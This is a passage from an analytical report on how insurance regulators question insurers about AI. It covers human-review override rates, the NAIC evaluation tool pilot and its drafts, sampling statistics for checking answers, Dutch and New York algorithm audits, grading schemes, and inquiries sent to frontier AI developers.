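The guidance suggests measuring the review process itself, for example through override and escalation rates. The insurer should also define what the reviewer has to do. State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), written for the state's own use of AI, is a decent starting point. Reviewers have to scan the output and verify the critical facts that would cause harm if wrong, and higher-risk uses need more detailed requirements. For repetitive work, such as reading text from scanned forms, checking a sample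 may be enough. Reviewers should also be able to accept responsibility for any mistake before they release the output. Accepting responsibility may make them more careful, but it won't help them catch errors they have no way of spotting.

### Whether people catch the errors

Experiments give good reason to doubt that they reliably do. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. With each image, the radiologists saw a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

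When the machine's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct in about 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the very experienced in 46%. An insurer therefore can't show that its review works just by listing the reviewers' qualifications, since even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. The study is a limited guide to insurance because it was a small laboratory exercise and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. A real system would probably make fewer errors, but reviewers who rarely see an error may be less alert to one.

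Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

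One likely reason is that the hotline staff had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. An adjuster who sees only a summary and a recommended decision has much less information. Regulators should therefore ask, "What does the reviewer see besides the recommendation, and does she record her own view before seeing it?" Deciding first takes longer, so an insurer might require it only for refusals and large claims.

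### When a low override rate is bad news

An insurer can easily mistake a low override rate for proof that the model is accurate. Suppose the health insurer's model recommends 10,000 denials of treatment in a year, and reviewers look at each one and overturn 50. The insurer could truthfully report that humans review every denial and agree with the model 99.5% of the time.

The regulator then has independent doctors check 200 of the 10,000 recommendations, picked at random, without showing them what the model or the reviewers decided. They find that 12 were wrong:

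- Error rate in the check: 12 ÷ 200 = 6%
- Estimated errors among all recommendations: 6% × 10,000 = 600
- Largest share that the reviewers could have caught: 50 ÷ 600 ≈ 8%

The 8% is a maximum because some of the 50 overrides may have been wrong. If ten of them reversed correct denials, the reviewers caught only 40 errors, or less than 7%. Either way, at least 550 patients were probably refused treatment that the insurer should have covered.

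With a sample of 200, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%, which means between 300 and 1,000 errors. Even if there were only 300, the reviewers caught no more than one in six, so it's fairly safe to conclude that they miss most errors.

Excellent reviewers could also have made the same 50 overrides. If the model had made only 50 errors and they had found every one, the override rate would still be 0.5%. The rate is therefore almost useless without an estimate of how often the model is wrong. A high rate is no more useful on its own, since reviewers may be overturning good recommendations.

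The time reviewers spend can help separate the two cases. Kovrr, a vendor, says in its blog post *Human in the loop how to tell review is real* that very few overrides combined with very short reviews are the strongest sign that a control has stopped operating. This is advice, not a research finding, but the reasoning is sound. Spending ten minutes on each of the 10,000 denials would take 1,667 hours, about a year's work for one full-time doctor. If the logs show a median of 40 seconds per review, the doctors can't have read many of the files.

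Kovrr also suggests reading a falling override rate as a sign that reviewers have come to trust the tool too much. That is less convincing, because the rate should also fall if the supplier has improved the model. The same post makes a better suggestion, which is for the insurer to add recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only three out of 40, the review is failing, whatever the override rate. The insurer must make sure that none of these planted denials reaches a patient, and it should use realistic errors, since anyone would notice an obvious one.

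The regulator's first follow-up should be about the patients, though. Reviewing the other 9,950 denials again, at ten minutes each, would take about as long as the original reviews should have taken. The insurer could start with the patients whose treatment can't wait.

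## Sending the questionnaire

A state regulator who wants override rates and review logs from a health insurer has to request them in a letter. The regulator usually starts by citing the legal authority, then fixes the scope, tailors the questions, settles confidentiality, sets a deadline, holds a call to clarify the terms, receives the answers and decides on follow-up. The Supplement's pilot is the best recent evidence of how this process works in practice, because twelve states used the same basic form during the same months.

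### The twelve-state pilot

In February 2026 the participating states released a plan, the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), which listed ten participants. California and Louisiana joined later. The states wanted to know whether the form helped insurers explain their governance and regulators understand the answers, and what training examiners would need. They agreed to focus on insurers based in their own states and to spend more time on high-risk systems than on back-office ones.

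The pilot began in March. The states had planned monthly calls to share lessons and avoid repeating each other's requests, but they met nearly every week, according to the NAIC minutes for August. Mondaq reports that they used the form in market conduct examinations, financial examinations, financial analyses and general inquiries, with property, life and health insurers. Each state could change or add questions. The states also surveyed the companies about the experience, with a 30 September deadline.

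It is unclear how many companies took part. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that Commissioner Ommen said ten insurers were set to participate. If twelve states each examined a local insurer, there would have been at least twelve insurers, so either the number grew or Ommen meant the ten states in the plan.

### Before the letter goes out

A regulator who adds the questionnaire to a planned examination already has the legal authority, a team and a timetable. A free-standing questionnaire needs its own legal basis. It is easy to copy the citation from an old examination letter by mistake, and the insurer's lawyers may then spend weeks disputing the request. Before sending the questionnaire, the regulator should ask the department's own lawyers whether the cited law lets it demand the answers and whether that law keeps them confidential, since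 the law could do one without the other.

The scope should name the companies, the lines of business and the purpose. It is hardest to define for insurance groups. Suppose the car insurer answers for its whole group but describes only its own governance programme, while the smaller company it bought last year still runs separate claims software under a separate manager. The answer would be wrong for the smaller company. Version 5.0 tells insurers to ask whether they should send several submissions when governance differs within the group, but it's safer for the regulator to list the companies in the letter.

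The February draft had a useful table that matched purposes to exhibits. For example, a regulator interested in past enforcement action over high-risk systems needed only Exhibit C, and one interested in types of data needed only Exhibit D. A regulator without a specific purpose in mind will probably send all four exhibits.

A regulator can tailor the questionnaire too little or too much. Version 5.0 has blanks for the regulator to fill in, including the materiality threshold, the business areas for the inventory and the number of months that counts as recent. If the letter goes out with "past X months" still in the heading, one insurer may count three months and another twelve. But if a state rewrites the definition of an AI system, it can't compare the answers it receives with those from other states, and insurers can't reuse answers they gave elsewhere. Deleting or adding questions is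 fairly harmless, but the definitions should stay as they are.

The department needs to secure the answers as well as promise confidentiality. The answers might reveal that the car insurer pays any claim that scores below 30 within a day, which would help a fraudster. A confidentiality statute may stop the department from publishing that, but it won't prevent theft. The NAIC itself had a cybersecurity event in the summer of 2026, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). People then raised concerns about a separate NAIC project, a portal for reporting cyber incidents, and the committee's chair, Michael Yaworsky of Florida, asked for a security review before it went further. He suggested a plain list of the security commitments that the NAIC makes to regulators and companies.

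A state could usefully put a similar list in its covering letter to tell insurers who will read the answers, where the department will store them, whether it will share them with other states and when it will delete them. An examiner can read the most sensitive documents at the insurer's office without taking a copy.

### From the deadline to the follow-up

The exhibits have a space for the date the insurer completed the form but not for a due date, so the due date has to go in the letter. A single deadline is usually a mistake, because an insurer might be able to send its existing inventory and policies within two weeks but need six for the narrative form of Exhibit B. The insurer will paste in policy text if it has too little time, but if it has too much, the first answers will be out of date when the last ones arrive.

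The letter should also specify the date that the answers describe. The NAIC's earlier drafts had one field for both an "as of" date and the completion date, and version 5.0 has only the completion date. If the car insurer completes the form on 30 September from an inventory it last updated in June, the form will omit an agent that began paying claims in July, and the regulator won't be able to tell from the form.

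Version 5.0 tells companies to put questions about the fields in writing. This leaves a good record, but it doesn't help an insurer that doesn't realise it has misunderstood a term. A half-hour call about a week after the letter works better, particularly if the two sides fill in one row together. The regulator might ask how the insurer would count the claims-scoring model. If the answer is three, because the software runs on three servers, the two sides have caught the error before it affects the other 59 systems. Someone who knows the models should be on the call, since lawyers on their own will tend to negotiate the scope. The regulator should then send a note of what was agreed, so that the two sides don't remember it differently in two months.

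When the answers arrive, it helps to check that they are complete before judging whether they are good. This includes checking that the page numbers lead to the right passages and that the insurer attached every document it cites. Blanks are especially hard to check. Under the instructions in the early drafts, an insurer left a row of Exhibit D blank if it didn't use that type of data, so a reader couldn't tell whether the insurer had left the row blank on purpose or forgotten it. Having the insurer write "none" solves this.

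The regulator can then stop, ask for clarification, send another exhibit or begin examination work. It helps to decide beforehand which answers will lead to which step, for instance by sending Exhibit C whenever an insurer has an agent able to pay claims. Otherwise examiners will disagree about which answers are worrying. (Version 7.0 leaves the separate decision of whether to verify an answer to the NAIC's handbooks for examiners.) The regulator should also tell the insurer when the inquiry is over, because a company that spends six weeks on a questionnaire and never hears back will put less effort into the next one.

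### From the early drafts to version 7.0

The NAIC circulated its first draft in 2025. On 19 November, the working group asked for line edits to version 2.0 by 2 December, according to the NAIC committee minutes. Dzurec's *Wrapping Up the Year at the Fall NAIC Meeting* reports that regulators went through the comments line by line that December without reaching definitive decisions. They did commit to a pilot, despite heavy criticism of the project from trade groups.

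| Draft | Time for comments | Some of the main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0, November 2025 | 13 days for line edits | Covered indirect as well as direct effects |
| February 2026 draft | Public sessions on key exhibits | Dropped indirect effects from the narrative questions and added "material" to several of them |
| Version 5.0, 31 August 2026 | 30 days | Separated systems from models and listed requests that had only been implied, such as the inventory |
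| Version 6.0, October 2026 | 14 days | Let regulators excuse some simpler models from Exhibits B to D |
| Version 7.0, November 2026 | Draft for adoption | Narrowed Exhibit D and added questions on changes and suppliers |

NAIC staff said the pilot led to changes in the questions in Exhibits B and C. In their summary of version 5.0, they also explained that pilot companies had often received several exhibits at once because the states were testing the whole form, and that ordinary inquiries might be smaller. Exhibit A no longer has two rows it had in February, for legal and compliance work and for services to insurance agents, but it isn't clear whether the pilot or the comment letters led to their removal.

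The timetable limited what the pilot could contribute. The NAIC published version 5.0 a month before the pilot ended, so only the first round of company survey responses could inform it. The comment period closed on 29 September, a day before the survey closed. Later responses informed version 6.0, but commenters had only two weeks to respond to that version. They still sent more than 20 letters, according to Legal 500.

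The pilot has produced very little public evidence on burden or usefulness, and no public figures for hours or costs. Nicole Crockett of Florida told the August meeting that the process had been effective because the states worked together closely, but her own state was helping to run the pilot. Ommen said at the same meeting that regulators were getting different kinds of response. That could reflect differences between insurers or different readings of the questions, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the answers.

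Whether the NAIC adopted the Supplement is also unconfirmed. It planned to "consider" version 7.0 for adoption at its autumn meeting. Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) confirms that the meeting took place in Dallas from 14 to 17 November, but Legal 500's article, dated 18 November, still describes the adoption as a plan. Describing the Supplement as adopted would first require checking the minutes of the vote.

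An insurer could receive the form whatever the outcome of the vote. Twelve states used an unadopted draft under powers they already had, and any other state could do the same.

### Duplicate requests and confidentiality

An insurer that operates in 30 states has 30 supervisors, and each could send its own version of the form. The life insurers' association, ACLI, asked states in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), a letter with line edits, to accept any answer an insurer had given another state in the past 12 months, unless they had a specific reason not to. A member of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which represents home and car insurers among others, also asked whether companies would have to give largely the same information to several regulators.

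The regulators responded by holding coordination calls and softening the wording on information insurers had already provided. In its late 2025 draft, the NAIC only told insurers to state when and how they had provided it. Since February, regulators "may accept" an earlier answer if it is still current, although ACLI had wanted "should" instead of "may".

Suppose Exhibit A takes the car insurer 80 hours the first time. If five more states each change the threshold and the period, and every new version takes 30 hours, the total is 80 + 5 × 30 = 230 hours. If the five states accept the first answer with a two-hour update, the total is 90 hours. The insurer's workload therefore depends mostly on whether other states accept the first answer, which the text leaves to each state. The pilot was a poor test of this problem because states focused on their own domestic insurers, so few companies are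 likely to have received the form twice. The text has a sentence on the industry's concern, but it offers little protection. A fixed core of questions, with each state's additions on a separate page, would help considerably.

Insurers did better on confidentiality. The late 2025 draft's confidentiality section was a single sentence, an instruction that regulators be prepared to cite their authority. ACLI wanted the form to apply the protections in two NAIC model laws, on corporate governance and market conduct, with a fallback for requests that neither law covers. The NAIC did not go that far, but in February it used almost the same words ACLI had proposed to tell regulators to cite all relevant confidentiality statutes. Version 5.0 adds that states will keep the information confidential, consistent with their own authority.

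This is probably as much as the NAIC can offer, since a questionnaire can't create a legal protection that state law doesn't provide. Answers to a free-standing inquiry may still be unprotected, because an examination statute may not apply. An insurer that receives such an inquiry should ask which law protects its answers before sending them.

ACLI also asked for the pilot to be voluntary, with no punitive measures and no unfair use of the findings in later examinations. The February plan contains no such promise, and it leaves states free to take other regulatory action on AI. The regulators had a reasonable case, since a department that finds an insurer wrongly refusing claims can hardly ignore it because the question came from a pilot. But companies that expect punishment will write guarded answers, so the states may have learned less about how well the questions work.

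### New duties through questions

Insurers also feared that questions would turn into rules. If a supervisor asks how a company notifies consumers about AI, the company may conclude that it has to notify them. ACLI pointed out that only a few states require notification and suggested deleting the question. It also wanted to remove the field on testing from Exhibit C because testing "is not required".

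The NAIC kept both subjects but changed some of the wording. In the late 2025 draft, the checklist covered how the insurer "ensures" that its systems are suitable for their intended use. By February, "evaluates" had replaced "ensures", which allows an insurer to answer that it checked and found a problem. The statement that the governance questions create no new requirements followed a suggestion from the property and casualty association. Its first wording was garbled, saying that the questions "do not create a requirement" that a framework is inadequate, and version 5.0 corrected it.

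This formally meets the objection, but insurers will still treat the questions as expectations, and their advisers encourage them to. Legal 500 expects the Supplement to shape what examiners look for, and Mondaq advises insurers outside the pilot states to prepare for it as the standard framework. Some of that pressure helps customers, as when an insurer starts testing its claims model because a regulator might ask about it. But a state that wants to require testing should pass a rule, so that insurers can comment on it and challenge it.

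The industry lost a related argument over what counts as an adverse outcome for a consumer. In the late 2025 draft, the outcome had to violate regulatory standards. Version 7.0 drops that condition, and insurers complain that lawful premium increases and non-renewals could now count. They are right about the effect, but the old definition was worse. An insurer would have reported only the outcomes it had already decided were illegal, and very few companies would write that on a form. Regulators could ease the concern by stating in the letter that reporting an outcome is not an admission of a violation.

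Version 7.0 eased the burden on insurers considerably. Besides the concessions on existing inventories and Exhibit D, it dropped a separate question on agentic AI from Exhibit C. But regulators kept one form for both market conduct and financial work, although ACLI had wanted a separate one for financial examinations. ACLI had a point, because an examiner worried about an insurer's reserves needs different details from one worried about refused claims. Until the NAIC splits the form, examiners will have to split it themselves when they tailor it.

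## Checking and grading the answers

When the form comes back, the examiner has to decide which answers to check, how thoroughly to check them and what to do about the wrong ones. Suppose the car insurer with 60 AI systems has rated six models high-risk and writes, "All high-risk models are independently validated." The examiner can accept that statement or ask for stronger evidence, which usually means more work for both sides.

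| Evidence | What the examiner gets | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The sentence on the form | The person who wrote it may not know, or may be describing a plan |
| Policy document | A rule that someone independent must validate each high-risk model before use | Staff may not follow the rule |
| Record that the control operated | Signed validation reports | The insurer chose which reports to send, and they may cover old versions |
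| Walkthrough | A validator retraces one validation in the real systems, from the request to the signature | It is a single case, and the insurer may have rehearsed it |
| Sample test | The examiner picks the validations and applies the same criteria to each | A validation can follow every step and still reach the wrong result |
| Re-performance | The examiner repeats part of a validation and compares the results | It takes so long that it covers only a model or two |

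The order is approximate. Six signed reports cover more models than one walkthrough, but a walkthrough gives the examiner a much better understanding of how the process works, and a sensible examiner does one before deciding what to test.

With only six models, the examiner can read all six reports instead of a sample, and check whether the validator helped to build the model, whether the validator and developer share a manager, which version the validator tested and whether the signature came before first use. Suppose four models meet all the criteria, but the fifth model's validator works for the developer's manager and the sixth model's validator tested a version that the insurer has since replaced. The accurate answer would then be "four out of six", which the examiner could not have learned from the policy.

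Re-performance might change the answer again. The validators reported an average error of 8% for one of the four, a model that estimates the cost of injury claims. The examiner runs the same test on last year's claims and gets 14%, because the validators had left out every claim that went to court.

The claims-scoring model would still escape notice because of its "moderate" rating, so the examiner should also check a few models rated below high.

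Agents need evidence of a more practical kind. Imsirovic told the working group, according to the NAIC minutes, that a company should be able to show that it has tested an agent's permissions, that it can reconstruct the agent's actions from logs and that it can return the process to a safe state. A policy can't establish any of those things, but a two-hour demonstration can go a long way. (At a frontier developer, the same demonstration requires access to models and logs that is much harder to arrange.)

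### Evidence in version 7.0

The NAIC pairs its questions with requests for supporting documents throughout the exhibits of version 7.0, so that regulators can check what managers say about governance, testing and human review. Legal 500 reports that the draft has no standards of fieldwork, which are rules on how much checking is enough. Regulators who are unsure whether asking questions is enough have to consult the NAIC's existing examination and analysis handbooks.

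Several commenters had proposed formal evidence frameworks, but the working group chose not to adopt them. It said the Supplement lacks fieldwork standards because it isn't meant to be used on its own. This is a fair reason, since examiners already follow the handbooks and a separate standard for AI could conflict with them. Any conflict would give an insurer's lawyers a new point to dispute. The tight timetable probably contributed to the decision too.

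The drawback is that two states could accept very different evidence for the same answer. One might be satisfied with a policy while the other reads every validation report, and both would record that they had corroborated the insurer's statement. A regulator can reduce this inconsistency by naming the evidence in the question: "For each high-risk model, attach the signed validation report for the version now in use." Insurers should expect such requests whatever the final text says. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) advises them to have evidence ready of how their controls operate in practice.

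### How many items to check

Six reports are easy to read, but some answers cover thousands of events. Suppose a large insurer made 2,000 changes to its models last year and claims that someone outside the development team approved each one. An *exception* is a change without that approval. If a share p of all changes are exceptions, the chance that a random sample of n changes contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

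With p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. If 5% or more of the changes lacked approval, the examiner would see a clean sample of 59 less than one time in twenty. Auditors therefore say that 59 items without an exception support 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 5%. With 300 clean items the limit falls to about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

A clean sample of 59 is compatible with dozens of unapproved changes, since 5% of 2,000 is 100. If the true rate were 2%, or 40 changes, the sample would still be clean about 30% of the time.

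If a sample of 59 contains one exception, the examiner can be 95% confident only that the exception rate is below about 8%. To bring that limit back down to 5%, the examiner would need a sample of 93 with no more than one exception. The examiner should choose the sample size and the allowed number of exceptions in advance, because anyone who keeps adding items until the result looks acceptable can no longer claim 95% confidence.

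The arithmetic assumes that the 59 changes are drawn at random and that the list they are drawn from is complete. If the insurer picks the 59, the calculation is invalid. If developers can release a change without logging it, the sample will miss the changes that matter most, so the examiner should compare the log with the software's release records before drawing the sample.

The items must also be independent, meaning the result for one doesn't affect the result for another. If a committee approved 40 of the 59 changes in a single meeting, the results mostly reflect that meeting, and the examiner has learned little about the rest of the year.

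Independent trials are especially hard to get in tests of AI systems. Suppose an examiner sends 300 payment requests without a valid approval to a test copy of the insurer's claims agent, and the agent pays none of them. If these were 300 separate situations, typical of what the agent will face, the failure rate is probably below 1%. At 500 such requests a week, that could still mean up to five wrongful payments a week. But if the examiner wrote 30 situations and reworded each one ten times, the agent may treat all ten versions alike. In the worst case, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to nearly 10%. Neither limit applies to a fraudster who tries one wording after another until something works, because those requests aren't a random sample, so the insurer needs a separate test for deliberate attacks.

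For small groups, the formula gives a larger sample than necessary. If there were only 100 changes, a sample of 45 with no missing approvals would be enough to be 95% confident that fewer than five of the 100 lacked approval. If there are fewer than about 50 items, it's usually simpler to check them all.

### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines how the national government spends money and carries out policy. In May 2022 it published an audit of nine government algorithms, with a full report in Dutch, *Algoritmes getoetst*, and a summary in English, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. The auditors chose algorithms that were in use, had a large impact on citizens or businesses, and seemed most likely to have problems. Seven were technically simple, such as the decision tree for housing benefit. The other two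 were a system that checks passport photographs and a police model that predicts where crime will occur.

The auditors used a framework of questions on governance, models and data, privacy, and IT controls. They asked the organisation to explain how it limited each risk and to supply supporting documents. At least two auditors judged the evidence, then judged it again after the organisation had a chance to respond and send more documents.

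Three of the nine algorithms met the requirements. Six organisations couldn't show that access to the algorithm and its data was limited to staff who needed it. The agency responsible for passport photographs had outsourced its algorithm without clear terms in the contract, and couldn't check that it still worked as intended or name the variables it used. Several organisations assumed that if there were no error messages, the algorithm had processed everyone's data correctly. Others pointed to general IT controls when the auditors wanted to see protection for the algorithm itself. Most of these organisations could probably have answered "yes" to a yes/no question such as "Do you have controls over access and accuracy?"

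The auditors selected algorithms for risk, so they warned against drawing conclusions about the whole government. Their findings don't show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms fail. They also worked mainly from documents and interviews, so they could establish that most organisations didn't test for bias, but not whether the algorithms were biased. The sample of nine was also small. Two years later the same office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The organisations hadn't properly assessed the risks of about half, and only 5% were in the official register.

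### New York's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to help make hiring or promotion decisions must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025.

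In the most useful part of the audit, the Comptroller's staff repeated the city's review of 32 companies' published bias audits. The city had found one case of non-compliance, while the staff found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The city had a formal workbook for these reviews and a technology office that could have helped, but it had used neither.

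The state auditors also tested the complaints route by calling the city's 311 information line. Three quarters of their test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. The city had received very few complaints and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But since most test calls never reached the department, the low number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying.

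The 17 are unconfirmed potential violations, counted by issue rather than by company. Researchers and campaigners already knew that the 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison excludes employers that published nothing, and there may be many of those. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit under the law and found 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, although some of the other companies may have no tool that the law covers. The bias audits also measure only differences in outcomes by race and gender (*Null Compliance*, 2024), so a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50 could still have a faultless audit.

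The Dutch auditors asked for the document behind each answer, and the New York auditors read files that someone had already read. Neither method is especially advanced, and any insurance department could use both.

### How to grade the answers

Once the examiner knows what is true, there are several ways to express how good or bad it is.

A *pass or fail* grade is hard to misread and suits requirements with a definite answer, such as whether an independent person validated the model before use. But it treats very different problems alike. Three of the six Dutch algorithms failed mainly on IT controls, and the other three had problems in several areas, but all six got the same verdict.

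*Maturity levels* describe how developed a company's process is, often from 1 (improvised) to 5 (continually improving). They help a company see its progress from year to year. But they measure the process, so a company with a level 4 validation process can still have a model that is wrong about a particular group of customers. Companies can also score higher by producing more paperwork, which gives large companies an advantage.

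*Weighted scores* turn the answers into one number, which makes it easy to rank companies. The danger is that good marks in most areas can make up for a complete failure in one. Suppose a supervisor scores the controls on an insurer's claims-paying agent out of 100, with a pass mark of 75:

| Control | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and records | 20% | 95 | 19 |
| Inventory | 20% | 90 | 18 |
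| Validation | 25% | 92 | 23 |
| Monitoring | 25% | 88 | 22 |
| Ability to stop the agent | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 82 |

The insurer passes comfortably, even though the off switch did nothing when the examiner tried it. A competitor whose switch worked would fail if it scored 72 on every item. Giving the switch more weight doesn't help much. If it counted for 15% and the other weights shrank in proportion, the first insurer would still score 77.

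The remedy is to name the critical controls in advance and let no company pass if one of them fails. The Dutch auditors graded this way. They first judged whether each control was effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk by default, though the auditors could lower the rating if something else limited the danger. An algorithm failed if it had at least one high risk on a main element. Their summary chart uses the same colour for medium and high risks, so readers can't tell which elements caused a failure.

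*Written findings with deadlines* are the best choice for most examinations, because no one can tell from a score of 82 what to fix. The Supplement has no rating scale, so an insurance examiner will normally write findings. Findings take the longest to write and are difficult to compare between companies, but a supervisor who wants to compare them can add a severity rating to each one.

### From a finding to a second check

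A good finding on the insurer's validation answer might read like this:

- **What the examiner found:** on 1 September, two of six high-risk models lacked an independent validation of the version in use.
- **What the insurer should have done:** its own policy requires one before first use.
- **Why it happened:** nobody tells the validators about new versions, and one validator reports to a developer's manager.
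- **Why it matters:** the two models affect about 300 customers a month.
- **What happens next:** an adjuster reviews every decision by the two models from this week, independent validators report on both within 90 days, and the chief risk officer changes the release process within 60.

Examiners most often skimp on the cause. Unless it fixes the cause, the insurer could validate the two models next month and release a third without validation in the spring. The temporary measure also needs some thought, because switching a model off is sometimes right but has drawbacks. The Dutch benefits office stopped using a risk model in July 2020 because it broke privacy rules, and then needed more staff to check applications by hand.

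For the second check, the examiner should look at model versions released after the deadline. The insurer will have dealt with the two models in the finding, so their reports are weak evidence of whether the release process has changed. If the insurer has released 12 new versions, the examiner can check all 12. If it has released none, it is too early to close the finding.

Supervisors also have to decide whose assurances to accept in the meantime. After the Dutch audit, the responsible minister asked the organisations' own technology and privacy officers whether it was safe to keep using the six algorithms. They concluded that it was, and she accepted this. Their conclusion may have been correct, but she was relying on staff of the organisations that had just failed the audit. Some of these organisations also disputed the audit's conclusions, and the Algemene Rekenkamer called the responses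 of the police and the migration directorate worrying. It promised to follow up on all its recommendations. NL Times reported that the police have since ended their crime-prediction system.

New York City agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better reviews of bias audits and more use of interviews and demonstrations. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations, and said only that it might look at some of them. Job applicants who may already have been affected are therefore no better off, even if the city handles later cases better.

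The Comptroller has also audited the city's own use of AI. A 2023 audit found that New York lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State New York, 2023). Three years later, another state audit raised concerns about the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. An auditor would still want to go through a few agencies' software contracts and count the AI tools missing from that report.

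## What frontier developers have already been asked

Governments have learned about frontier AI mainly by asking the few companies that train it, much as New York City learns which AI tools its agencies use by asking the agencies. For most of their existence, these companies had no supervisor comparable to an insurance department. An international organisation, a campaigning non-profit, and consumer and privacy regulators questioned them instead. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, began using formal powers to question them about safety and security.

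### Two voluntary questionnaires

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the *Hiroshima Process*. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for companies to describe how they apply the code. The framework has seven sections, covering risk identification, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling of AI content, safety research, and wider social benefits. The questions include how a company defines and classifies AI risks, how it tests systems before they leave development, and whether it uses other organisations' incident reports to identify risks.

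Twenty organisations answered in the first round, and the OECD published their replies in April 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon took part, but Meta and xAI did not. The OECD doesn't verify the answers. Most questions are also about the whole organisation, so the answers may not show how a particular model was tested. For example, a company can accurately reply that it has experts try to make its models misbehave, even if it released one of them after a hurried test.

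The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, sends companies a survey for its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of experts uses the replies, along with public documents, to grade each company. The survey focuses on subjects that companies rarely publish much about: whistleblower protection, outside testing before release, and internal deployment (a developer's own use of its models).

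Five of eight companies returned the survey for the December 2025 edition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The institute published the replies and gave no company an overall grade above C+. The survey is short, covers internal deployment directly and uses the same questions for competing companies, which few official instruments have done. However, its grades mix safety with openness, because a company that says nothing can't get credit for good practices, and companies may feel that the institute, a campaigning organisation, has already made up its mind about them.

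### The US Federal Trade Commission

In July 2023 the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for answers and documents. The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had treated consumers unfairly or deceptively over privacy, data security or false statements about people. The *Washington Post* made the demand public.

It had 49 questions and 17 requests for documents. They covered, among other things:

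- where OpenAI got its training data, and how it removed personal information
- how it assessed risks before releasing a new model
- what it had done to stop its products from making false or disparaging statements about real people
- what happened in March 2023, when a software fault showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details

The last item resembles a question an insurance examiner would ask. It concerns one dated event, for which engineers would have logs, and OpenAI had to supply documents as well as an account. OpenAI's answers never became public, so other developers and regulators could copy the questions but learned almost nothing from the answers. No complaint or finding is publicly known to have followed.

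In September 2025 the FTC used its section 6(b) power to order Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. The orders covered how the companies make money from users' attention, how they approve chatbot characters, and how they test and monitor for harm to children before and after release. The FTC normally uses such answers to write a general report on an industry, which is useful for policy but comes out slowly and usually doesn't show how each company answered.

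In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting a wider inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Its questions were not public at that point, so it is not yet clear whether the inquiry covers areas beyond consumer protection, such as internal deployment.

### European privacy authorities and a US survey

Europe's national privacy regulators coordinate through the European Data Protection Board. After Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the board set up a task force, which wrote a common questionnaire for the regulators to use with OpenAI. The board published it in May 2024, attached to the task force's report. The questions cover, among other things, the source of personal data used in training, the legal basis for using it, and how people can exercise their rights over it.

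The report gave only preliminary views, and each authority remained responsible for its own investigation. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, which OpenAI challenged in court. The questionnaire is a good model for coordination, since a dozen authorities could otherwise have each sent their own version. But privacy law limits what the questionnaire can cover, and a model that could help someone attack a power grid might raise no privacy question.

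The US Commerce Department came closer to asking about that kind of danger. In September 2024 its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a compulsory survey of companies that planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or that had very large computing clusters. It had already run a pilot survey earlier that year. Under the proposal, companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of activities planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, with 30 days to answer, on:

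- the company's training activities, and its physical and cyber security
- who owns and holds the *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, and how the company protects them
- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities

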